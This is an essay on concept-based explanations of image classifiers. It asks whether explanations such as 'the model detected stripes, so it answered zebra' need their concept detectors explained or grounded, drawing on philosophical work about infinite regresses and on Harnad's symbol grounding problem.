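# Whether concept-based explanations of classifiers need the concepts themselves grounded

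## The two steps in a concept-based explanation

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision by citing properties that people have words for. The usual setting is image classification, where a model assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose it assigns a photograph to the class "zebra". A concept-based explanation would be that the model detected "striped", and that "striped" counts in favour of "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) made this the field's standard example. This explanation leaves open how the model recognises stripes, and it isn't obvious that it is any good until someone has answered that question.

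### Classifiers, layers and activations

The classifier receives the photograph as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. In nearly all the work on concepts, the classifier is a neural network, which consists of layers of small units called neurons. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a neuron as a weighted sum followed by an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, which the online article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes as the amount the neuron fires. Each layer's activations feed the next layer, and the last layer gives a score for every class. A training procedure compares the network's answers with the correct labels on many example pictures and shifts the weights in the direction that should reduce the errors.

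A modern network learns its own features from raw pixels. *Learned Features*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, contrasts this with older classifiers, for which engineers built features by hand from colours or edge detectors. Training rewards the network for predicting the right class, whether or not those features have names in English. Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty of interpretation in geometric terms. The activations of one layer are a list of numbers, so they mark a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. People think in a different space, whose directions are concepts such as "striped", and an interpretation is a map from the first space to the second.

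We can cut the network at one layer. The first part, $h$, turns the photograph $x$ into activations $z = h(x)$, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into a class $y = g(z)$.

### From heat maps to concepts

Before concept-based explanations, people commonly explained an image classifier with a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency or attribution map. One version colours each pixel by how much the score for "zebra" would change if that pixel changed slightly. On the zebra photograph, the animal's flank might light up. This is useful, because a map that highlighted the grass instead would be a reason to suspect the model. But the flank is striped, black and white, short-haired and part of a large four-legged outline, and the map may look the same whichever of these features the network used.

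*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a heat map cannot settle whether a network recognised a golf ball by its dimples or by its round shape. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three portraits that a model sorts into three different age groups, including 3–7 and over 60, yet all three heat maps mark the region around the eyes. The paper's heat maps for bird species nearly always mark the head or upper body, whatever the species. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the problem as a gap between where a network "is looking", meaning which pixels affect the score, and what it "is seeing", meaning which property of those pixels affects the score.

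Kim and colleagues also found that people misread heat maps even when the question was about location. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see roughly which cue each one relied on. Fifty people looked at heat maps from some of these networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test covered two heat-map methods and one artificial task. The comparison was also uneven, because Kim and colleagues checked their own concept scores directly against the networks' behaviour and showed people only the heat maps. Still, the caption and the object were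 in different parts of the image, so heat maps should have been good at showing which one mattered.

Their alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts from examples. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and finds the direction in activation space that separates the two groups, called a concept activation vector (CAV). The analyst then checks, for each zebra photograph, whether a small push of its activations in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. The concept's TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would. A TCAV score of 0.8 means that a push in the "striped" direction would raise the "zebra" score for 80% of them.

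*Detecting Concepts*, Li's chapter in the same textbook, gives an example using Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. With 50 pictures per concept, "striped" passed a significance test for the class "zebra" and "dotted" failed. "Zigzagged" also passed, perhaps because the network uses stripes and zigzags separately, or perhaps because both vectors pick up alternating dark and light bands. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how moving the activations along the vector affects the "zebra" output, not what in a picture moves them that way.

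### Input to concept, concept to class

The zigzag puzzle arises because a concept-based explanation joins two steps. One runs from input to concept: a photograph goes in and a score for "striped" comes out. The other runs from concept to class: the score for "striped" bears on the score for "zebra". Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, supply notation for this. A concept is a function $c$ that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1. The detector reads the number off the activations with some further function $e$, so that

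$$c(x) = e(h(x)).$$

Everything inside $c$ belongs to the step from input to concept. The usual explanation describes the relation between the value $c(x)$ and the class.

A made-up example shows how little of $c$ affects the explanation. Suppose a model scores the photograph 0.9 for "striped" and 0.8 for "has hooves", and computes its "zebra" score as four times the "striped" score plus the "has hooves" score, which gives 4.4. The explanation is that stripes contributed 3.6 of the 4.4. Now suppose we replace the stripe detector with one that reacts to dry grass and also returns 0.9 here, because zebras often stand in dry grass. The explanation stays the same, because it depends on the detector only through its output.

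Published definitions have the same shape. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, split a vision model into an encoder and a head, which are $h$ and $g$ under other names, and treat the head's input as a set of concepts, each either present or absent. An abductive explanation is then a set of concepts, with none to spare, that keeps the model's answer fixed even when one erases all the others from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a set, again with none to spare, whose erasure changes the answer. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" on its own turned out to be sufficient. That is a real discovery about the model, since a harbour is no part of a ship. But the encoder's role in the definition is to turn the picture into activations, and the explaining begins after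 that. (Canizales and colleagues also speak of two steps. Theirs are the researcher's: find the vector for a concept, then measure its impact.)

In the tutorial *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga give a principled argument for stopping there, based on conditional independence. If the class depends on the picture only through a compressed representation, anyone who has that representation can ignore the picture when working out how the model reached the class. Likewise, if the class depends on the activations only through the concept scores, the remaining activations add nothing once the scores are known. The argument is correct about the step from concept to class whenever the independence holds, but it doesn't show that a score measures stripes. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga make it a separate condition that "red" mean the same in the model as it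 does to a person.

The later step is not always clear, and some methods partly explain the earlier one. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) notes that the function from concepts to class is itself often a black box, which designers accept for the sake of accuracy. For the step from input to concept, De Santis and colleagues draw a heat map of where in the photograph the network detects "striped", because a TCAV score alone makes it hard to check that the intended concept produced the score. *Show and Tell* (2025) and Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, also pair concepts with maps. These maps could expose the dry-grass detector, but, like heat maps for a class, they show where the network responds without showing which feature it responds to. If the flank is highlighted for "striped", the stripes, the contrast or the texture of the hide could have raised the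 score.

### What counts as a concept

How much is missing depends on the definition of a concept, and the literature has not agreed on one. Li defines a concept about as broadly as possible, as any abstraction, such as a colour, an object or an idea. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compares several narrower definitions.

The most common definition of a concept is a high-level feature of the input that people can interpret, or more simply a notion that ordinary language can describe, such as "fluffy" or "ear". Under this definition, "striped" means what English speakers mean by it, so a detector for it can be wrong.

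Other researchers, including Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, take a concept to be a meaningful region of an image. They concede that a precise definition "is not easy" and ask instead that a concept's examples be meaningful, resemble one another and matter to the prediction. Their method cuts photographs of a class into segments and groups the segments whose activations are close together. Each group is a concept, such as patches of zebra skin, and people name it afterwards. In tests with 30 participants, people picked the odd one out from six images 99% of the time, so the groups are coherent. When other questions asked for a one-word description, on average only 56% of participants gave the most common word or a synonym. A detector of this kind can hardly be wrong about its own group, but the name people give the group can be wrong.

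The same paper also tests collages made by pasting segments from a class's four most important concepts at random onto a blank background. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. So patches of hide can be enough for the network to answer "zebra" without a zebra's shape. This is strong evidence about the step from concept to class, but it doesn't show which property of the patches the network uses.

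Researchers in symbolic AI treat a concept as a logical predicate, which is true or false of an object and linked to other predicates by rules. If a head is part of a person, then detecting a head should imply a person. If stripes need at least two shades, then high scores for "striped" and "plain white all over" can't both be right for the same coat. Unlike the other definitions, this one provides a way to find inconsistencies in a set of scores without looking at the picture. Lee and colleagues consider this view underexplored in work on explaining networks.

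Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function from inputs to numbers, which is a less demanding definition than any of these. It covers both the concept a person has in mind and the detector meant to match it. When the user specifies the concept, the goal is to have $e(h(x)) \approx c(x)$. Much of the argument over grounding is about whether this approximation holds. The detector's builder checks it on labelled examples, but a stripe detector can agree with people on all of those for reasons unrelated to stripes.

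Freiesleben asks when a part of a model represents a concept, but leaves open what concepts are. He requires that the part activate when the model is given instances of the concept, and that removing or altering the part remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. These conditions correspond roughly to the two steps. But the co-activation condition requires only that the part respond to striped things, not that anyone explain how it does so.

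### Finished models and models built around concepts

Post-hoc methods such as TCAV look for concepts in the activations of an already trained classifier. The alternative is to build the model around concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), for example, computes concept scores and then predicts the class from them.

The description in steps fits a CBM better than a post-hoc method. In a CBM, the computation is a chain, $x \to c \to y$, and the score for "striped" lies on the path to "zebra". In a post-hoc method, the activations $z$ feed two branches, one leading to the class and the other to the researcher's "striped" score, and the classifier would give the same answer without the second branch. "The model detected stripes" is therefore already an inference in the post-hoc case, and the researcher needs further evidence, such as the effect of pushing or erasing the concept,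 that the class depends on what the detector measures.

Building the concepts into the model removes that doubt but leaves the one about meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) points out that, because the function from concepts to class is typically shallow, one can trace a wrong label back to a wrong concept score. One can't trace the error further in this way, because the part of a CBM that produces the concept scores is still a neural network. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) call the prediction of concepts in standard CBMs "black-box". They warn that a score labeled "has stripes" may rest on some other texture or on the background, and that users have no direct way to find out. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) raises the same worry about birds,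 where a model may predict "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole.

Suppose the stripe detector responds to dry grass rather than stripes. It is still true that the model answered "zebra" because its "striped" score was high, but false that it did so because the animal has stripes. A concept-based explanation can establish the first claim without any look inside the detector, but its wording makes it easy for readers to believe the second.

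If the step from input to concept is unexplained, an explanation of the step from concept to class may fail, or it may stand but give the reader less than it seems to. If it fails, every concept-based explanation needs an account of how its detectors work, and a critic can make the same demand of that account and of every one after it. If it only gives the reader less, then evidence that the detector tracks stripes might be enough, even if nobody can explain how it does so.

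## The regress argument, premise by premise

The critic's demand for an account of every detector, and then of whatever that account cites, depends on four premises.

1. A concept-based explanation of a prediction cites the model's having detected some concept C.
2. Detecting C is the same kind of feat as detecting the class, so it needs explaining just as much.
3. An explanation gives understanding only if someone has also explained whatever it cites.
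4. The only way to explain the detection of C is to cite the detection of further concepts.

If all four premises are true, no concept-based explanation is ever complete. "Zebra" is explained by "striped", which must itself be explained, perhaps by "alternating bands", and each further concept needs an explanation too.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Colamonaco and colleagues come closest to stating it in print. They complain that the concepts in a CBM "lack low-level grounding", and conclude that the model is interpretable only if we assume its concepts mean what their names suggest. But they think example images can provide this grounding, so they reject premise 4, and they don't argue that an unexplained concept explains nothing. The pattern in premise 4 appears elsewhere. The review *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) suggests refining the concept ZEBRA by connecting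 it to the sub-concepts HORSELIKE and STRIPED. Someone who wants to know how a network recognises a zebra will probably also want to know how it recognises something as HORSELIKE.

The word "complete" is ambiguous. If an explanation is incomplete whenever it leaves a further question open, then nearly every explanation is incomplete, and this is no reason to distrust the ones that cite concepts. The argument undermines concept-based explanations only if it shows that they give no understanding, which requires premise 3.

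*The Infinite Regress*, a chapter of John Passmore's *Philosophical Reasoning* (1961), contrasts two claims. The first, that every event has a cause, gives an endless series, but we can start and stop looking for causes wherever we like. The second is that to know that an event has happened, one must know how it came about. If so, nobody could know that anything had happened, because they would first have to know about its cause, and before that about the cause's cause. We can make the same contrast for classifiers. The claim that every detection has an explanation is harmless, but the claim that one must understand whatever explains a detection in order to understand the detection makes understanding impossible unless the series stops somewhere.

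Philosophers distinguish vicious regresses from benign ones. Daniel Nolan's *Infinite Barbarians* (2019) defines a regress, or endless series, as vicious if having it makes a theory undesirable or unacceptable, and benign if it is no problem or even a merit. These definitions leave open whether a given regress is bad, so a critic who points out that the why-questions never end must also explain what is bad about that.

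The argument doesn't need premise 2 if premise 3 holds in this general form. If everything an explanation cites needs explaining, it doesn't matter whether stripes are anything like zebras. Premise 2 becomes important if premise 3 fails, because the critic can then make a narrower complaint, that the explanation cites the same sort of thing it was supposed to explain.

### Does an explanation need explaining?

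The best case for premise 3 treats understanding as something passed from one fact to another. Ross Cameron's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this kind of thinking with borrowed sugar. Anne has no sugar, so she borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Nobody in the chain has lost a bag, yet Anne has gained one that seems to have come from nowhere. Leibniz reasoned similarly that objects made of parts get their reality from those parts, so something at the bottom must have reality of its own. If understanding works this way, we can get an understanding of "zebra" from "striped" only if we already understand "striped", and premise 3 is right.

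In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton denies that understanding works like this. He gives the example of the moon, whose same side always faces the earth because it orbits the earth in exactly the time it takes to spin once on its axis. We can ask why the two periods are equal, and that's an excellent question, but a person who can't answer it has still learned why we always see the same side. Lipton calls the series of such questions the "why regress" and considers it benign. An explanation can provide understanding that we don't have of the explanation itself, so he concludes that understanding isn't a substance that the explanation transmits to what it explains.

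Lipton doesn't prove this from anything more basic. He relies on the reader to agree that the moon explanation is a good one, and treats the benign why regress as a fact that any theory of explanation has to fit. A defender of premise 3 could disagree and hold that nobody understands why we see one side of the moon until physics has explained everything. That position is consistent, but it makes the complaint apply to astronomy as much as to concepts or neural networks.

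Lipton uses the why regress to test five views of understanding, which helps show where premise 3 might come from. The view that understanding a fact means having a good reason to believe it fails, because that reason needs a reason of its own. The view that explanations reduce the strange to the familiar has trouble too, if only what we already understand counts as familiar. So does the view that an explanation shows that something had to happen, if only what is necessary can confer necessity. Lipton gives a "maybe" to the view that explanations unify by fitting a phenomenon into a wider pattern. Only the causal view passes outright, because we can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C.

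The causal view suits concept-based explanations well. Suppose an analyst lowers a model's "striped" score, leaves the other scores alone, and sees the "zebra" score drop. The analyst has found a cause of the zebra answer, whatever raised the "striped" score. Lipton prefers the causal view but admits that it doesn't cover every explanation. If someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air, more of them will be near the horizontal than the vertical at any moment, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. This is a good explanation, but it cites no cause. Concept-based explanations, though, are mostly meant to be causal.

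The view that understanding is having a reason to believe may also explain why premise 3 is tempting. When someone tells us that the model answered "zebra" because it detected stripes, we need a reason to believe that it detected stripes. Evidence can give us that reason without an explanation of how the model detected them, but it's easy to assume that we need the explanation too.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) shows what such evidence can look like. The method keeps the true state of a concept, $c_i$, apart from the predictor's verdict on it, $\hat{c}_i$, each being 1 for present and 0 for absent. It then estimates from a labelled test set how likely each verdict is given each true state,

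$$\Pr(\hat{c}_i = h \mid c_i = t).$$

Suppose a stripe predictor fires on 90% of striped pictures and 10% of the others, and that a fifth of all pictures contain stripes. Out of 100 pictures, it fires on 18 with stripes and 8 without, so when it fires, stripes are present about 69% of the time. We can measure this without looking inside the predictor. The figure can mislead, because a predictor that responds to dry grass would also do well if the striped animals in the test set were standing in dry grass. The remedy is a better test, with zebras on snow and brown horses on the savannah, which may not require any account of how the predictor works.

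The new mechanist model of explanation, from the philosophy of science, gives premise 3 some support. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four standard models of explanation, including this one, all apply to neural networks. On the new mechanist model, we explain a phenomenon by identifying, without gaps, the parts and activities that bring it about. If the phenomenon is that this photograph led to the answer "zebra", an account that begins with the concept scores has a gap at the start, where the detector should be. There is no gap if the phenomenon is only that these scores led to "zebra". This seems to me the most respectable version of the critic's complaint, but it doesn't produce a regress. An account of protein synthesis has to mention the ribosome and the binding of messenger RNA to it, but it doesn't have to explain why molecules bind. So the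 mechanist would ask for one more stage of explanation and could then be satisfied.

Erasmus and colleagues themselves hold that whether something is an explanation doesn't depend on whether it gives anyone understanding. They argue that adding complexity to an explanation can't stop it from being one. For example, if we deduce a fact from a law, and then replace the law with several smaller laws that jointly entail it, the deduction is harder to follow but still explains the fact. If they're right, "it detected stripes" could count as an explanation even if premise 3 were true, and the dispute would be only about how much understanding it gives.

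More explanation does not always bring more understanding, either. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to pick out the concepts in a picture and then use an explanation to guess the model's answer. Participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, and 56.8% when they had 32. When offered a choice of explanations with between 4 and 64 concepts, only 6% preferred 64, which is the number produced by explaining each of eight concepts with eight more. The participants saw flat lists, and a layered explanation might be easier because readers can ignore the lower layers. Even so, a reader who insisted on premise 3 could easily end up understanding less.

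### How much understanding is missing

Leaving the detector unexplained can still have a drawback, and Kareem Khalifa offers a way to describe it in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*. He is replying to a different paper of Lipton's, from 2009, in which Lipton argues that people can understand why something happens without having an explanation of it. For example, someone might grasp why planets appear to move backwards by watching a mechanical model of the solar system, or understand a complicated machine from long practice in using it, without being able to put that understanding into words.

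Khalifa agrees that these people understand something, but he holds that explanation remains the ideal by which to measure understanding. He argues that for every such case there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give the person everything they already have and something more. Neither side of this exchange is about the why regress, so it isn't a defence of premise 3. But Khalifa's view does make understanding a matter of degree. He thinks that even a student who has learned a correct explanation by rote has some understanding, and that further causal details would add to it. How the network detects stripes is one such detail behind the answer "zebra". So on this view, a person who knows only that stripes mattered understands less than they could, which is a much weaker claim than premise 3.

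Part of Khalifa's measure comes from James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In the made-up model from earlier, the "zebra" score is four times the "striped" score plus the "has hooves" score, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gave 4.4. The explanation lets us work out that if the "striped" score had been 0.2, the "zebra" score would have been 1.6. But it doesn't let us work out what would have happened if someone had painted the animal brown or photographed it on snow, because those are changes to the picture and the formula starts from the concept scores. For that we need to know what the detector responds to, although we could find out by testing it on pictures of painted zebras and zebras on snow.

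Khalifa's other conditions are harder for concept-based explanations to meet. One is that the explanation must be correct. A doctor who misdiagnoses a patient, however sensibly, misunderstands why the patient has the symptoms. In the same way, a person who attributes the answer "zebra" to the animal's stripes when the detector responds to dry grass misunderstands the answer rather than partly understanding it. Khalifa also argues that to know an explanation, a person must be able to rule out its rivals, since otherwise they have only made a lucky guess.

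I think this gives the critic a better premise than premise 3. Someone who cites stripes should be able to exclude dry grass and other plausible rivals. That may take a lot of work on the detector, and how much is worthwhile depends on what the reader wants the explanation for. But the work is finite and doesn't generate a regress.

### Zebra or horse, and recognising anything at all

The regress is still vicious for some questions. A person might ask two different questions about the zebra photograph: "Why did the network answer 'zebra' and not 'horse'?" and "How does this network recognise any visual property at all?"

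The "striped" score explains why the model chose "zebra" over "horse". Suppose the made-up model's "horse" score is 2 plus the "has hooves" score. For our photograph, "horse" then scores 2.8 and "zebra" scores 4.4. Hooves add 0.8 to both, so they don't affect which class wins. If we set "striped" to zero, "zebra" falls to 0.8 and "horse" wins. If these are the only two classes, "striped" on its own is what Canizales and colleagues call a contrastive explanation, and "has hooves" isn't part of it. We can see that the "striped" score made the difference without knowing how the model detects stripes. HORSELIKE, the more worrying half of the analysis of ZEBRA, isn't part of the explanation either, because a horse is horselike too.

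Saying that a classifier recognises zebras by recognising stripes doesn't explain how it recognises visual properties in general. Being striped is itself a visual property, so the explanation assumes the ability in question. Citing edges or dark bands to explain how it recognises stripes would assume that ability again.

Passmore describes this contrast in general terms. If we're puzzled that several philosophers write in a similar style, it may help to learn that they all imitate the same philosopher. If we're puzzled about how different things can have *anything* in common, it doesn't help to learn that they all imitate the same thing, since that is one more thing they have in common. Likewise, a hole in the flyscreen explains why there are flies in the house, but no object would explain why anything exists. Attempts to answer these general questions fail because, in the respect that matters,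 the explanation has the same form as the thing it was meant to explain. Passmore thinks that the first step already shows the failure, and that the endless series just makes it vivid. So if stripes don't explain how the classifier recognises visual properties in general, we don't need to go on to bands and edges, because nothing further down the list will explain it either.

Philosophers also put this as a distinction between local and global explanation. A local explanation tells us why some particular thing has a feature, and a global one tells us why anything has it. Ricki Bliss, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers an endless chain of things that each exist because of the next. She argues that everything in the chain has a perfectly good explanation, but that how anything exists at all remains unexplained. The chain is therefore benign if we're asking about its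 members one at a time and vicious if we're asking the general question. Graham Priest makes the same point with an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it is active. Each active object has its neighbour to explain it, but nothing in the row explains why the whole row is active rather than passive, so Priest says that explanation "must come from elsewhere".

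All of a neural network's features come from the same arithmetic on trained weights, and an account of that arithmetic could help with the general question without naming any further concept.

It isn't always obvious which kind of question we're asking. "How does the network recognise animals?" is fairly general, but stripes can be part of a good answer because they aren't animals. "How does the network recognise textures?" is less general, but "by recognising stripes" is a bad answer because stripes are a texture. An answer is bad if the concept it cites falls within the range of the question. Premise 2 leaves the critic this narrower complaint, and I think it's correct, but it counts against a concept-based explanation only when someone offers the explanation as an answer to a question whose range includes the concept it cites.

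A further distinction, which the encyclopedia article takes from Bob Hale, helps explain what is wrong with premise 3. Suppose we explain why one thing has a feature by citing another thing that has it. The explanation is *transmissive* if the second thing's having the feature is part of the explanation, and *non-transmissive* if it isn't. Peter Klein uses the distinction to defend endless chains of reasons for a belief. On his view, a good reason must itself be justified, but this isn't what makes it a reason. It might be a reason simply because it makes the belief more probable.

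In the zebra case, whether the explanation is transmissive depends on which feature we mean. If the feature is that the network recognises something, the explanation is transmissive. The network's recognising stripes partly explains why it recognised a zebra, since without it the "zebra" score would have stayed low. This is why a series of such explanations never tells us how the network recognises anything. If the feature is that *we* understand something, the explanation is non-transmissive. We understand the answer "zebra" because we know that the "striped" score produced it, whether or not we also understand the "striped" score. Premise 3 wrongly treats explanations as transmissive for understanding as well as for recognition.

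Klein requires the further reasons to exist, even if the believer never goes through them. The parallel requirement for a classifier would be that every concept score has an explanation, whether or not anybody knows it. A network meets this requirement easily, because a computation always produces the score.

We might still have a good reason to want the general account. Cameron has argued elsewhere, as his article reports, that one explanation covering many facts is better than a separate explanation for each, even if both are complete. Francesco Orilia doubts that stopping at a foundation gives us this advantage. An account of how layers of neurons come to compute visual features would cover stripes, hooves and everything else the network picks up. That would be a merit, but it wouldn't make "because of the stripes" a bad answer to the question about the horse.

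### Are concepts easier than classes?

Premise 2 might be false if concepts are special in some way. Passmore points out that one can always escape an infinite regress by claiming a privilege for one of the steps, and that the argument then depends on whether that step deserves it. He discusses Gilbert Ryle's attack on the idea that an action is intelligent only because intelligent thinking came before it. A defender of the idea could say that intelligent thinking is just thinking in syllogisms, and that we can see whether a piece of thinking has that form. This stops the regress, but "intelligent" now means one thing for thoughts and another for actions.

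Someone could argue the same way about stripes. Perhaps detecting stripes just consists in comparing the brightness of neighbouring strips of the image. If so, it requires no further concept, and "recognising" stripes is a simpler task than recognising a zebra. Only research on the insides of networks can show whether detectors do break down into simpler parts in this way, as minds do in Dennett's account of them as made of ever stupider homunculi.

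Many people would grant concepts the privilege because they think concepts are simpler than classes. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this an implicit assumption of concept-based methods, since we expect a model to learn "bed" first and then use it to predict "bedroom". They checked the assumption by training a simple linear classifier for each concept on the features of an existing network. They scored the results with normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing its target above the rest and adjusts for how common the target is.

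The concepts were much harder than the classes they were used to explain. For scenes, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the 365 classes. For CUB, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the classes. The classifier for "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five most important concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door", with "bathtub" at 11.1%. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder than the scene.

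The comparison isn't entirely even, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while each concept got a linear classifier on features that hadn't been trained for it. Features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, though. There were also exceptions. "Roller coaster", for example, scored 73.0%, while "water park", the class it helped to explain, scored only 38.3%. These results are also about large vocabularies of concepts, and "striped" may well be easier to detect than most. But they do show that one can't assume a concept is easier to detect than the class it helps to explain.

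This counts against premise 1 more than against the privilege, even though it seems to help the critic. If a network is bad at telling whether there's a bathtub in the picture, it probably didn't answer "bathroom" because it detected a bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and hold that a concept-based explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. In that case, the problem with the bathtub explanation is that it's likely false, and explaining the bathtub detector wouldn't help.

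Also, detecting a concept can be hard without being the same kind of task as classification. A long multiplication may consist of many easy additions, and a difficult detector may likewise consist of easy parts. Premise 2 therefore confuses how well a model detects a concept with what kind of process it uses, and the scores measure only how well the model detects it.

### Did the model detect the concept?

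The word "detected" makes premise 1 ambiguous, although the premise seems only to describe what concept-based explanations are. A smoke alarm that goes off because of steam hasn't detected smoke. Similarly, an explanation may cite only $\hat{c}$, the model's verdict about stripes, or it may also cite $c$, the stripes themselves. Experiments on probes and concept activation vectors are relevant to this premise because they test whether the network uses what a researcher can read out of its activations.

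A CBM at least exposes its concept scores. But *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* argues that even in a CBM, high accuracy on both concepts and classes doesn't establish that the predictions go through concepts a person could recognise in the picture. The class predictor might get information by a route that bypasses the scores, or the scores might carry information about the class that their names don't express. The audit therefore tests whether the exposed scores alone are enough to reconstruct the model's predictions, and whether each score peaks on the part of the image that a person would look at.

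Failing these tests would be worse for an explanation than the regress, because it would mean that the model hadn't detected the concept in the first place. But the failure would count only against that explanation of that model, and another might pass, whereas the regress argument was meant to apply to all concept-based explanations.

### Where the series stops

Premise 4 is hard to believe about an actual classifier. The encyclopedia article compares two regresses with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many numbers. This troubles nobody, because there's no reason to think the numbers run out. If every event is caused by an earlier event, there are infinitely many past events. This is more troubling, because there is good evidence that past time is finite. An endless series is objectionable in a domain that we independently know to be finite.

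A typical image classifier is such a domain. The scene network that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, a ResNet18, has eighteen layers. If it computed each concept from concepts it had detected earlier, tracing the computation back would eventually lead to the pixels, which aren't detections of concepts. So the network must compute at least some concepts from something other than detected concepts, and premise 4 is false as a claim about what happens inside it.

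The critic could instead mean that *people* can explain a detection only by naming more concepts. This reading also has a problem, because lists of concepts are finite. Ramaswamy and colleagues count 112 concepts in a standard CBM for birds and 1,197 in the collection that researchers most often use to explain scene classifiers. If we explain each concept using others from the list, we must eventually go in a circle or leave the list. Dictionaries are in the same position, since they define words with words. Philosophers called coherentists accept a circle or a web of mutual support, while foundationalists want a stopping point. A coherentist might find some of that support in rules that connect concepts, such as the rule that a head implies a body.

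A foundationalist would most obviously end the regress at the network's arithmetic. The critic will object that nobody can follow a description of a stripe detector that consists of thousands of weights. Erasmus and colleagues would reply that the description is still an explanation, even if nobody can understand it, and that making it understandable is a separate task, which they call interpretation. The reply is fair, but it does little to help someone who wanted to understand the detector.

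Colamonaco and colleagues have another way to explain a concept without using more concept words. Their model treats "red" as present if part of the image looks like one of its stored examples of red things, and a person can look at those examples. However, the network still has to compute which parts of the image look like which examples.

These stopping points explain different things. The arithmetic can show how the network's comparison produced a score of 0.9, and the example images may show that the name "striped" fits, but either can leave the other question open. So a person who asks for the concept to be "grounded" could be asking how the score is computed or whether the name fits.

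## What it means for a concept to be grounded

Grounding a concept can also mean showing how a symbol inside a machine has any meaning of its own, which is how the word "grounding" entered AI. Harnad (1990) raised this question in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* about programs that only manipulate symbols, years before anyone used concepts to explain image classifiers.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

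Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists of more unfamiliar characters, so the learner can't find out what anything means just by looking it up. Someone who already speaks English could still learn the language, though with great difficulty. Codebreakers do something similar by drawing on their first language and some idea of what people write about. Harnad thinks a learner with no first language couldn't do it, even with access to all of Chinese literature. A program that handles symbols only by their shapes is in the same position. People can interpret its output as being about horses, but they supply the meaning, as they do with the marks in a book.

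Harnad gives the example of a Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra". The definition amounts to "striped horse", which doesn't help a reader who can't already recognise horses and stripes.

Harnad proposes to ground some symbols by connecting them to two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. An iconic representation is an inner copy of the pattern that an object produces on the senses, such as the outline of a horse on the retina. A creature can tell how alike two views are by superimposing their copies and registering the mismatch. It can't tell from the copies alone which things are horses, because the copies for horses shade gradually into those for mules and donkeys. For that it needs a categorical representation, which is the output of a feature detector that discards most of the copy and keeps only what reliably separates horses from things that could be mistaken for them.

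Names attach to the categorical representations, and new names can then come from combining old ones:

$$\text{"zebra"} = \text{"horse"} \;\&\; \text{"stripes"}$$

"Zebra" is connected to the world through two simpler names, "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had learned to identify horses and stripes, and knew that a zebra is a striped horse, could recognize a zebra the first time they saw one.

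Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the feature detectors from examples and corrections. His categorical representations are therefore much like concept detectors, and a CBM that predicts "zebra" from concept scores has roughly the layout he proposed. But he also required that the names attached to detectors combine into statements such as "a zebra is a striped horse". Without this, he says, they give only an "inert taxonomy". A CBM's weighted sum of concept scores doesn't form such statements.

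Harnad says in a note that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. In his view, a system that does its job doesn't need symbols with meaning of their own, though he thinks grounding might improve robots and machine vision. An image classifier is usually built as a tool rather than as a model of the mind.

### How many words have to come from the world

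Harnad claims only that some words must be at the bottom, not that these are "horse" and "stripes". *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which Harnad co-wrote, estimates how many there are. Its method is easiest to follow on a made-up dictionary of seven words.

| Word | Definition | Words it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |
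| horse | an animal with a mane | animal, mane |
| mane | the hair of a horse | hair, horse |
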